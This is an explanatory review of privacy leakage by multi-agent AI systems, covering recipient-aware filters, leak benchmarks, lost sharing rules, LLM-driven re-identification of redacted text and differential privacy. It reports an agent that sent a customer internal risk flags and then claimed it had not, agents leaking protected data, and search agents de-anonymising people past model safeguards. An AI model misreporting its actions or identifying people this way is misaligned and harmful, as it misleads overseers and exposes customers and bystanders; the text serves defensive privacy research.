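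A connector filter alone cannot ensure that data reach only approved recipients, because it acts before the agent decides where to send them. The filter can replace a value with a placeholder that trusted software later converts back for an approved recipient, but a later component must then decide which recipients are approved.

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that checks each message, tool call or memory entry before delivery. It transforms a detected value only if the policy does not allow the recipient to have it. RECONS replaces account numbers with encrypted strings of a similar format and names with pseudonyms, and it uses a language model to rewrite sensitive prose. If none of these methods works, it redacts the value.

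### How the arrangement of agents changes who receives data

Before testing the filter, Ogundoyin and Ikram measured how data spread without one. They ran 485 AgentLeak tasks that involve real coordination between agents, each in six arrangements of two to ten agents, and recorded all seven channels. In every arrangement, about 61% to 63% of tasks had at least one unauthorised disclosure. The number of agents made little difference to whether data leaked, but it did affect who received the leaked data.

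With seven agents in ordinary use, protected data reached an added agent in 35.3% of tasks when a single coordinator directed the others, 44.1% when all the agents could talk to one another, and 49.9% when they formed a hierarchy. This comparison between systems of the same size is more informative than the paper's headline result, that disclosure to newly added agents rose from 0% to 52.2%, because the 0% is for a two-agent system, which by definition has no added agents.

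This ranking doesn't hold in general. When the researchers repeated the test in AutoGen, another framework for building agents, the hierarchy did better than the open arrangement. In the hierarchy, a value often reached the agents at the bottom only if several others repeated it in turn. When a value had to pass through at least one intermediary, it reached an added agent in 2.8% of runs, compared with 34.0% when direct contact was possible. In LangGraph, the framework used in the main test, intermediaries made no such difference, probably because its agents share a record of the task.

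Frameworks also differed widely in how often they leaked. With the same model and tasks, the rate was 43.4% in AutoGen and 0.3% in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). But in a later benchmark with other models and harder tasks, described below, all five agents built on ADK leaked in more than three quarters of tasks, so the 0.3% rate is not a good reason to choose it.

In longer runs, when one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the reply disclosed protected data in 25.9% of turns. The rate was below 3% for every other kind of turn, including handoffs and closing summaries. The researchers scripted these turns, so the result does not show how often real agents ask each other to confirm values.

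### How well the recipient-aware filter worked

The detector in RECONS combines patterns, name recognition, a zero-shot entity model and, for free text, a language model. On 80 development tasks, it found 85.0% of names, addresses and amounts, 65.1% of values with a fixed format, and 36.0% of values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. The 36.0% figure covers only the stages before the language model. In a check on 60 examples, the language model identified 39 of 40 sensitive passages and raised no false alarms, but that sample is too small to show how well it would do in general.

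Recall also varied by channel, even for the same type of value.

| Channel | Recall on fixed-format values, before tuning | Protected values still exposed with RECONS, all types |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 85.3% | 25.2% |
| Logs | 83.7% | 19.8% |
| Files produced | 79.3% | 31.0% |
| Final answer | 73.7% | 32.5% |
| Tool outputs | 71.6% | 26.5% |
| Shared memory | 40.5% (entries written) | 32.2% |
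| Tool arguments | 39.2% | 43.9% |

Tool arguments and memory entries are short, structured fields with little surrounding text, and OpenAI's detector also did badly under those conditions. This weakness matters because data are most likely to leave the organisation through tool arguments. Some of it is easy to fix. Adding one pattern for local phone numbers raised recall on those numbers from 19.6% to 99.3%, although overall recall after tuning was still only 66.7%.

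For the final test, Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the other 405 tasks in all six arrangements. Protected values appeared in the traffic 34,581 times when the recipient was not allowed to have them and 303 times when the recipient was.

| Filter | Forbidden values still exposed | Permitted values kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% as reported |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
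| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS with a check on the recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The 96.7% is a share of values that were already present in the traffic, so a figure near 100% is expected without a filter. It does not mean that agents leak almost everything they read. Compared with that baseline, every filter removed roughly two thirds or more of the forbidden values, and leakage was almost the same with RECONS as with plain redaction.

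Undetected values accounted for 9,657 (95.5%) of the 10,116 exposures that remained with RECONS. Better rules about recipients would not prevent these exposures. Another 452 occurred where the system could not identify the recipient, which is the case for every channel except messages and reads from memory. Values that depend on meaning were the most likely to remain exposed, at 55.7%.

RECONS preserved 94.1% of permitted values, compared with 20.5% for redacting everything detected. The permitted values that survived full redaction were presumably ones the detector had missed. That would also explain why Presidio, with its weaker detection, kept more permitted values.

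The exact size of this advantage is uncertain because all 303 permitted cases come from just 10 tasks. The reported 0.0% for no filter also raises some doubt about how the measure works. That figure is hard to understand, since nothing can be removed without a filter.

The fixed list is a more serious problem for the paper's argument. It names the fields that a task may disclose, regardless of who receives them, yet it kept all the permitted values and let through only 0.56 percentage points more of the forbidden ones. Nearly all the benefit over plain redaction therefore came from having a list of permitted fields. Of the 2,092 disclosures that the policy forbade in the development tests, the fixed list let through 50 that checking the recipient stopped. I expect checking the recipient to matter more in tasks like the one with two partners, but this test contains too few permitted disclosures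 to show that.

The researchers tried looking beyond the next recipient by blocking any value that the recipient could conceivably forward to an unauthorised agent. This rule blocked 14 of the 17 permitted disclosures in the development set, usually for no benefit, because an agent that can forward a value often doesn't. They left the rule out of the final filter.

### What agents do with sensitive data that reach them

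Data that get past a filter cause harm only if the agent then mishandles them. In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published an evaluation of how often agents mishandle data when there is no attacker (Baek et al.). They gave three unnamed models 12 ordinary office tasks, such as welcoming new employees, processing refunds and writing public help pages. The agents received all tool output unredacted. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times per model.

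The agents met at least 80% of the safety criteria in every set of runs, but the share of runs with no mistake in either the work or the handling of data ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%. One task, on software vulnerabilities, was to write issues and reports that outsiders could read, using material that included passwords and internal network addresses. In the Korean institute's runs of this task, the agents met nearly all the criteria for the work itself, but they met all the safety criteria in only one run in ten.

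Agents usually recognised obvious secrets such as passwords, but did worse with information that is sensitive only in context, or when a user pressed them. In one task, a customer whose laptop order was late pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models traced the order correctly every time, but none of those runs was fully safe. The third model met every safety criterion on the same task, so the choice of model matters a lot for safety.

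A connector filter might not have prevented these failures. It could remove passwords and access tokens, but the agent had to read correspondence with the supplier to trace the laptop. The filter would have had to remove the supplier's name and prices from that correspondence and leave the news about delivery. Standard lists of sensitive data types do not include supplier prices.

An agent's own account of what it disclosed is not reliable either. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It sent the customer a message listing them, including a "critical" risk level, then reported that it had not revealed them. An organisation that wants to know what leaked has to inspect the agent's messages and tool calls.

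Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a larger scale. Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, has 936 tasks in 11 applications, including email, documents, calendars and chat. It counts a leak when an agent sends a protected detail to someone who should not have it. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK.

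These rates are useful for comparing agents and types of data, but much less useful for predicting leaks in a particular company, because they don't estimate how often agents leak in normal use. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to create opportunities for oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that needs no other documents, and then kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The agents also did not receive the privacy rules that the benchmark applied.

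Running each task five times instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one leak from 32.5% to 46.0% for the best agent, and from 49.4% to 68.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, also in Claude Code. If the best agent had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking on every run of every task, its five-run figure would be about 86%. The actual figure is much lower because leaks are concentrated in certain tasks, where they recur. A company that tests an agent once on its own typical tasks would find many of the tasks that leak but miss a substantial minority.

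On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Ogundoyin and Ikram found a similar pattern in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which rarely forwarded account numbers or birth dates but passed on criminal history in 63.6% of cases. Detectors also generally work better on the types of data that agents leak less. A filter that removes card numbers therefore adds protection for data that agents already leak relatively rarely, but does little for the details they leak most often.

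### Summaries that drop the sharing rules

People often attach conditions to what they share. A customer might write that the company may use her mobile number for this refund but should not put it on file. If the support agent summarises her ticket for the billing agent, the summary may include the number but leave out the condition, and the billing agent would then have no way to know about it.

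*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 invented cases from areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each case contained facts that the next agent needed, sensitive details that it did not need to disclose, and phrases limiting how the agent could use the information. A language model scored how well the summary preserved the facts and the limiting phrases, from 0 (missing) to 1 (fully preserved).

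In summaries without a length limit, the limiting phrases scored about 0.80. With a limit of 25 words, they fell to about 0.57, while the facts stayed close to the maximum. When a model must write a short summary, it keeps what the next agent needs to do the job, which seldom includes a warning about confidentiality. Agent systems often limit summary length to save space, so the problem is likely to be common in long tasks.

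The wording of the rule also affected disclosure. When the next agent received a sensitive detail with a vague phrase such as "use discretion", it disclosed the detail in 73% of cases with GPT-5-mini, 50% with DeepSeek-R1-32B and 38% with Qwen3-32B. With an explicit restriction, all three models disclosed it in less than 15% of cases. These are small or older models, and stronger ones may interpret vague phrases more cautiously, but making a restriction explicit takes almost no effort.

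Passing on the whole conversation did not solve the problem, because a single agent that could read all the original restrictions still leaked more often than one that received a handoff with the restrictions in a form that software can apply. Wang and colleagues also found that telling the summarising agent to preserve the restrictions helped only partly, as did deleting the exact sensitive phrases from the text.

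The method that worked was to attach a list of permitted audiences to the data as a separate field. With a correct list, neither of the two main models leaked in any of 48 tests. But the researchers derived the list from the benchmark's own answers, so this is the best possible case. When they deliberately listed the wrong audiences, data leaked in 44 of 48 tests, the same as with no restriction.

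RECONS depends on the same thing, because it takes its permissions from the rules that came with each task. A company would have to write those rules for its own mailboxes and tickets. It could ask a language model to write them, but models did this unreliably in Thornton and colleagues' synthetic clinic. When a leak would be serious, someone who knows who should receive the data probably has to write or check the rules.

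## Identifying people from correctly redacted text

A filter can remove Ruth Pellow's name, card number and API key from her support ticket, but her job as harbour pilot in a small town the ticket names still identifies her. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a few ordinary details can identify a person in a table of records. Language models with web search can now identify people from such details in free text, for a few dollars or less per person.

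### How few details it takes

A direct identifier is enough to reach a person without other information. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) gives the examples of a name with an address and a name with a phone number. She defines a quasi-identifier as a set of details that together belong to only one person, or almost only one. Pellow's job and town form a quasi-identifier, although neither alone would identify her. Many writers also use the term for each detail in the set.

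In the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers a copy of the medical records of about 135,000 employees and relatives, and sold another copy to industry. The records had no names but included each patient's ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20, which gave the same three details beside each voter's name. The state's governor, William Weld, lived there. Six people on the list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his medical records.

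This works because there are far more possible combinations of ZIP code, sex and birth date than there were voters on the list. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so with two sexes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years, there are 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. If combinations were assigned at random, about 86% of voters would have a unique one.

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex probably single out 87% of Americans. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got 63.3%. His method gave 61% for 1990, so population changes do not explain the gap. Golle could not explain it because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method. His figure is better to quote because he published enough for others to check it.

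Golle starts from the number of people, n, who have the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth. If births fall evenly over the year, the expected number who share their birthday with nobody else in the group is

n × (364/365)^(n − 1).

The median American under 50 belongs to a group of about 200. For a group of that size, the formula gives about 116 people, or 58%, who share a birthday with no one else in it. Golle's national results show how much identification depends on the level of detail.

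| Birth details known, in addition to sex | Singled out within a county | Singled out within a ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| Full date | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Month and year | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Year only | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A filter that keeps only the year of a birth date would therefore remove nearly all of this risk, and an agent could still tell roughly how old a customer is.

A person whose details are unique in the population can be named only if they also appear in a list that the searcher can get. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports a later test in which Sweeney tried to name volunteers in a public genetics project. Of about 579 who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, she named 241, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names matched its records, allowing for nicknames.

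### k-anonymity and its limits

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a safeguard. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. Someone who knows those values for a person can then narrow the search to no fewer than k rows. To reach a chosen k, the data holder makes values less precise or deletes them.

Sweeney's example is a table of eleven patients with k = 2. It shortens birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to the first four digits. Two rows describe black women born in 1965 in the same area, so nobody can tell which row belongs to which woman. But both rows list hypertension, so anyone who knows that such a woman is in the table learns her diagnosis.

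The method also assumes, as Sweeney states, that the data holder can tell which details might appear in outside sources. This is reasonable for a table with a column of ZIP codes, but much less so for Pellow's ticket, which has no columns and in which any remark could match something on the web.

The Netflix case showed that film ratings can identify people, even though no standard list of identifiers includes them and a filter would have had no reason to remove them. Netflix released ratings by about half a million subscribers, without their names, for a competition. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then linked anonymous ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a handful of film preferences was enough. Each person has rated only a tiny share of all the films, so two people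 seldom have the same selection, particularly of obscure films.

### The case for de-identification

Some specialists think these famous cases give a misleading picture. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, called Sweeney's work important but did not accept that it discredits de-identification. The Massachusetts records contained full birth dates and ZIP codes, which a careful data holder would have removed.

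*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) is the main evidence on this side. It found 14 published cases in which someone had actually re-identified people. On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 47.8%), and most of the studies were small.

The data holder had followed a recognised standard in only two of the 14 cases. One of those two involved health data, and its success rate was 0.00013, or about one record in 7,700. El Emam and colleagues accepted two standards, both from the US health-privacy rules. One requires a statistical expert to find that the risk is very low. The other, called Safe Harbor, requires the removal of 18 kinds of information, including names, all parts of dates except the year, and places smaller than a state. The first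 three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area has more than 20,000 people.

One result is thin support for the view that standards work, and El Emam and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to draw conclusions about de-identification methods either way. They also pointed out that researchers are less likely to attempt or publish attacks with low success rates, which would make the 26% too high, while someone who succeeds for a dubious purpose has reason to keep quiet. In a later correction, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all the authors did consulting on de-identification. These financial interests don't invalidate the review, but independent replication would be valuable.

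### Whether those conditions hold for agents

The reassuring result came from records that met the Safe Harbor standard, which most connector filters do not meet. Safe Harbor would remove the name of Pellow's town, while the filters that Yashwant and colleagues tested leave city names in by design. The last of Safe Harbor's 18 categories is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, which would arguably cover the job of the only harbour pilot in town. A detector that works from a list of data types cannot look for such a characteristic.

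The older evidence is also of little use for assessing free text. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* points out that none of the six published attacks on health data involved clinical text. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* describes a more recent literature search, which ran to November 2024 but also concentrated on data in tables.

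The risk of re-identification also depends on access to outside information. The paper on clinical text found no published methods of re-identification that work when the data holder strictly controls access and prevents users from linking the data to other sources. A hospital can do this by keeping the records in a secure system without an internet connection. An agent with a mailbox connector and a web search tool, by contrast, has both the redacted text and a means of looking people up. Anyone else who obtains the text, for example from the agent's logs, can also use their own search agent.

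### From guessing attributes to naming people

Early work on language models and redacted text concerned attributes, such as a writer's age, occupation or income. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer such attributes from the context of people's writing, without having encountered the person before. In 2025, they tested text in which software had masked named entities, such as names, places and dates. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could still infer 66.3% of the attributes. Knowing that someone is a nurse in her forties narrows the search for her name.

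*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, January 2026) showed that models with web search could sometimes identify people from redacted interviews. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI, after redacting some details. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and Li's search agent linked six of those to a specific publication. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors leaves a short list of candidates. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes, and the models' safeguards did not stop the agent.

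Li reported the result to Anthropic, which replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That may be fair for this dataset, but an organisation that redacts its customers' email usually intends the redaction as a safeguard.

Lermen and colleagues followed in February with much larger tests. They selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, summarised each user's posts, and removed names, usernames and web links. A search agent then named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per person. On the Anthropic interviews, the same approach identified nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and gave two other answers that appeared to be wrong. No list of the real participants is public, so the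 researchers had to judge these matches themselves.

They also tested matching without web search, in which the system had to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to its owner's Hacker News account among about 89,000 candidates. When set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. A version of the Netflix method, adapted to professional details such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. A skilled investigator would also recognise the clues that the language models used, and Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mainly reduce the effort involved. Text that was safe because nobody would spend a day identifying the person behind it may no longer be safe.

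These rates overstate how easily people in general can be identified. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. The redaction also left in employers and schools. A harder test matched people's comments in one film forum with their comments in others, and the system found only 2.8% of users when 99% of its answers had to be correct.

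The film test also showed that the risk grows quickly with the amount of text. When 90% of its answers had to be correct, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single ticket may reveal little about a customer, but a connector to a mailbox can return years of messages from the same person, and the details accumulate even if each message is correctly redacted.

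### AgentDoxx: 822 people with known identities

The interviews that Anthropic published have no answer key, so nobody can tell exactly how many identifications are right or how well a defence works. Wen and Li (2026) solved this problem in *AgentDoxx* by creating invented interviews with people whose identities they knew. They chose 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and had linked to web pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write an interview with each person about using AI at work.

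The model was instructed to hint at direct identifiers without stating them. Two other models then flagged interviews with possible problems for manual review, and the team removed all personal names. They also removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. Thirty people who tried to tell the invented interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

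Wen and Li told the models to identify the interviewee. They tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning setting and search access. Models with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the software hid results from r/IAmA. The five strongest combinations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards.

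A configuration got credit if any name it offered was correct, and most of the names were wrong. But the models' confidence ratings separated correct names from wrong ones quite well. For the six best configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the model marked as high confidence. Someone who wanted to identify people in bulk could therefore discard most of the errors without checking names by hand.

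The test for a correct name is somewhat lenient. It accepts any guess that scores at least 0.80 on a standard measure of similarity to the right name, so it would accept "John Snow" for "John Smith", which scores about 0.85. Few wrong guesses are likely to be that similar, so this probably has little effect on the results.

Turning off web search reduced the risk but did not remove it. Without search, three downloadable models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. With search, the models failed mostly because they did not find the right page. They identified the person in 91.2% of cases where the name appeared in the search results, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53.3% of interviews.

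The risk also varied by occupation. Averaged over all configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's field, university and publications usually identify one person, while all the actors in a film share that credit.

### What entity masking achieved

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 configurations had already identified the interviewee. They chose the sample to include both people whom nearly every configuration could name and people whom only one or two could. The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 configurations after each treatment.

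| Treatment | Characters changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Redaction of passages that a specially trained model selects | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| False details in place of true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Original text, with an instruction to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

After Presidio had masked the text, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the sampled interviews. That rate can't be applied to redacted documents in general, because the sample excluded everyone whom no configuration had named. Across the full set, at least one configuration succeeded on 506 of the 822 interviews, or 62%. The 85.3% also counts a success by any of 12 attacker configurations, which is a severe test but a realistic one for text that may reach many people.

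The true combined figure for the 12 configurations may be higher than 85.3%, because Kimi K3 alone has that success rate on the masked text. Both numbers can be right only if the other 11 configurations identified nobody whom Kimi K3 had missed, but they did identify such people when Wen and Li inserted false details.

Presidio had little to remove because the interviews already lacked personal names and most other direct identifiers. The experiment therefore shows that a standard detector adds little once the obvious identifiers are gone. People were identified from ordinary wording, such as a role described together with a project and a period of years.

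False details worked better than masking, partly because they led the models toward the wrong person. But some models treated the conflicting details as a transcription error and still named the right person. A wrong identification may also harm a stranger instead. Inserting false details is impractical for a support agent that has to act on the facts in a ticket.

### Privacy instructions and search results

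The instruction to protect privacy reduced correct naming more than any treatment of the text, but its effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified at least 95% of the people without the instruction and none with it. Gemini 3.7 Flash still named half of them with the instruction, which had almost no effect on the older Llama 4 Maverick.

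The instruction reduced correct answers much more than it reduced how often the person's name appeared in the search results, which fell from 76.6% of runs to 43.8%. Among the answers that withheld a name, 37% came after the model had retrieved it, and 58% still described the person, often in enough detail for someone else to search for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, but it had retrieved the right name in 62% of interviews.

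This is a practical problem for a connector filter because search results, like other tool outputs, are added to the transcript. The filter may remove Pellow's name from the ticket, but a web search a few steps later can bring it back, and the provider and anyone with access to the logs can then read it. The search queries also send details from the ticket to the company that runs the search engine. Someone who checks only the agent's final answers would miss both leaks.

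### How far the results apply to ordinary agents

Wen and Li instructed their models to identify people, which a support agent is not normally told to do. Their accuracy figures therefore show what a determined person could do with redacted text, but are a poor estimate of how often an agent would identify a customer by accident. Accidental identification can also happen, however. Wen and Li cite a 2026 study by Ko and colleagues in which models worked out identities during apparently harmless analysis, without being told to.

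The people in AgentDoxx had public web pages and chose to publicise themselves. More than half were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the whole population.

The same paper also reports a test on a less selective group, all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews. Wen and Li counted a match only when a model identified the same person in at least three of four runs, mostly with high confidence. Under that rule, 43 interviews (3.4%) were matched, far below 48%. The 3.4% rate may be too low, because the test used weaker models than the best in AgentDoxx and discarded inconsistent answers, or too high, because no one can confirm the matches. Models also found 27 of the 43 matches when their instructions never mentioned identifying anyone.

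For redacted text about ordinary working people, an organisation should probably expect an identification rate closer to a few per cent than to 48%. In a company with 100,000 customers, 3% would still be 3,000 people, disproportionately those with distinctive jobs.

### Rewriting text against a simulated attacker

If ordinary wording identifies people, a defence has to find and change the risky wording. One approach is to have a language model simulate an attacker, rewrite the text based on what the model can infer, and repeat. Staab and colleagues built such a system in 2025, but their simulated attacker had no web search. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) presents AURA, a system in which a model with web search first finds the details in a text that could identify its author. Other models then rewrite only the passages that contain those details,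 and the system chooses the version that reveals least.

Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. After each treatment, they used three models with web search to try to identify the interviewees again. To measure how much information the rewriting preserved, they used another model to check how many of 4,758 pairs of facts it could still recover. Each pair linked something about the interviewee's background to something the interviewee had said.

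| Treatment | People identified, out of 53 (lowest and highest of three attackers) | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' system | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, version with the best-preserved text | 2 to 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

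Presidio again left half or more of the people identifiable. The brief instructions protected people better than the detailed ones, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change. Replacing words at random gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but the setting that stopped every attacker also left nothing that the checking model could recover.

AURA clearly did best among the methods that left usable text. It mainly lost facts about who the people were, and kept 97.5% of the separate facts about what they had said. That would suit a researcher who studies opinions about AI better than a support agent whose task depends on the customer's circumstances.

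The result is promising, but the sample is small and the attackers in the test were not the strongest available by the end of 2026. Tianshi Li wrote or co-wrote all three papers on the Anthropic interviews other than Lermen and colleagues', so much of this evidence comes from one research group. AURA would be awkward to run inside a connector. It sends the original text to a model with web search, which could disclose the details the organisation wants to protect, and it needs several rounds of model calls before the agent can read anything. It seems better suited to documents an organisation can prepare in advance.

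### Other people in the text

Most of this research aims to protect one person per document, usually the author, but work email and tickets mention many people. Oh and colleagues addressed this in April 2026 with a benchmark of 675 documents that describe 1,712 people. The documents are European Court of Human Rights judgments and synthetic online posts. After applying each anonymisation method, they had an attacking model infer whatever it could about everyone in the text, across 15 types of information such as age, nationality, occupation and employer.

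Their main measure is the share of personal facts that the attacker can no longer infer:

collective protection = 1 − (facts still inferable ÷ facts inferable from the original).

Suppose Pellow's ticket originally reveals six facts about her and two about a colleague, and after redaction an attacker can still infer one of hers and both of his. Collective protection is 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%, even though the colleague has no protection. Oh and colleagues therefore also average each person's protection rate, which gives about 42% here.

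On the court judgments, a conventional masking model completely masked 99.7% of direct identifiers, but collective protection was 33.0%, meaning the attacker could still infer two thirds of the facts. This exposes people much less than naming them would, since the measure gives a person's sex the same weight as a passport number, and a single remaining pronoun can reveal someone's sex. The judgments are also public, so the attacking model may have recognised some cases from its training.

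Better protection usually meant lower text quality, which Oh and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 by combining ratings of readability and meaning with a measure of how much of the original wording survived. When they told language models to find and redact personal information in the judgments, GPT-4.1 protected 67.4% of the facts with a quality score of 0.754. The small model Llama 3.1 8B protected only 39.6% with a quality score of 0.961.

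Staab and colleagues' method, which rewrites text against a simulated attacker, did best on the short online posts, where it reached 87.0% protection with GPT-4.1 and a quality score of 0.820. On the long judgments, the same system reached only 35.9% protection. It mainly removed facts about the person who brought the case and left many about the other people. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 47.2% of the facts about that person but 36.2% of the facts about everyone in the document. An organisation using such a system on support tickets would need to run it for each person mentioned, including colleagues and relatives who never contacted the company.

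## Combining harmless results into a sensitive conclusion

A redaction filter usually checks each tool output separately, so it cannot detect a secret that is revealed only when several outputs are combined. In a benchmark built around such secrets, six models disclosed them in 86% to 91% of cases. A search through 179,098 instances and pairs from a different set of agent tasks found no confirmed case. Most of this difference probably comes from how the researchers wrote the tasks, and neither result measures how often the problem occurs in everyday work.

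### Two permitted totals

Statisticians faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Suppose a company's pay database returns totals but rejects any query about fewer than three people. A manager asks for the total pay of the five people in a department and gets $310,000. She then asks for the total for the four who joined before June and gets $252,000. Both queries follow the rule, and neither answer contains a name or an individual salary, but the difference between them shows that the one person who joined later earns $58,000.

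This method is called query differencing. The database could remember earlier questions and refuse the second one, but two managers could ask one question each and compare answers. Rounding doesn't help much either. Rounded to the nearest $10,000, the totals are $310,000 and $250,000, and the difference of $60,000 is still close to the true salary.

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows that a database will reveal its individual records if it answers enough questions accurately enough, even when each answer looks harmless. The paper models a database as a list of yes-or-no facts, one per person. A user can ask how many people in a chosen group have a "yes", and the database answers with some error. Each answer rules out some of the possible lists, and after enough questions, every remaining list agrees with the true one almost everywhere. The user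 can therefore reconstruct nearly the whole database unless the errors are at least on the order of the square root of the number of people, which is 100 for a database of 10,000.

### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues continued this line of work by adding random noise, drawn from a carefully chosen distribution, to each true answer. The resulting guarantee is differential privacy. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with privacy loss ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

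Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so the output reveals very little about any individual.

Privacy losses add up over queries. If each of 50 answers has a loss of 0.1, the total is 5, and the factor grows to about 148, which is a very weak guarantee. With more refined accounting, the total grows more slowly over a long series of queries, but it still grows. Whoever runs the database must therefore set a total budget and stop answering when it runs out.

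The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest change one person could make to the answer. In the standard method, the average error is that maximum change divided by ε. One person changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.1 the average error is 10, which hardly matters in a count of 20,000 customers. If the maximum salary is $200,000, the average error in a pay total is $2 million. That makes the total for a five-person department useless, but it changes the average salary of 100,000 employees by only $20.

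Retrieved documents are more like the five-person department. To refund Ruth Pellow, an agent needs to know what happened to her in particular. Differential privacy would require the agent's input to be almost equally likely whether or not her ticket existed, so the agent could not learn that the company had charged her twice. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* presents the method as a tool for statistical analysis, which aims to learn about a population.

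Researchers have adapted differential privacy to retrieval-augmented generation, and it could suit questions such as what customers complain about most. But Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent issues many queries in one session, and that accounting for the total privacy loss is still an open problem.

### The mosaic effect in agents

In intelligence work, the mosaic effect means that unclassified pieces of information can reveal something classified when combined. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in a bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It infers that the employee may be looking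 for a job with the competitor and includes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

A connector filter would remove little. It might replace the guest's name, but it would leave the guest's occupation, and the web search contains none of the usual kinds of personal data. To detect that the search was sensitive, the filter would have to analyze it together with the other three results.

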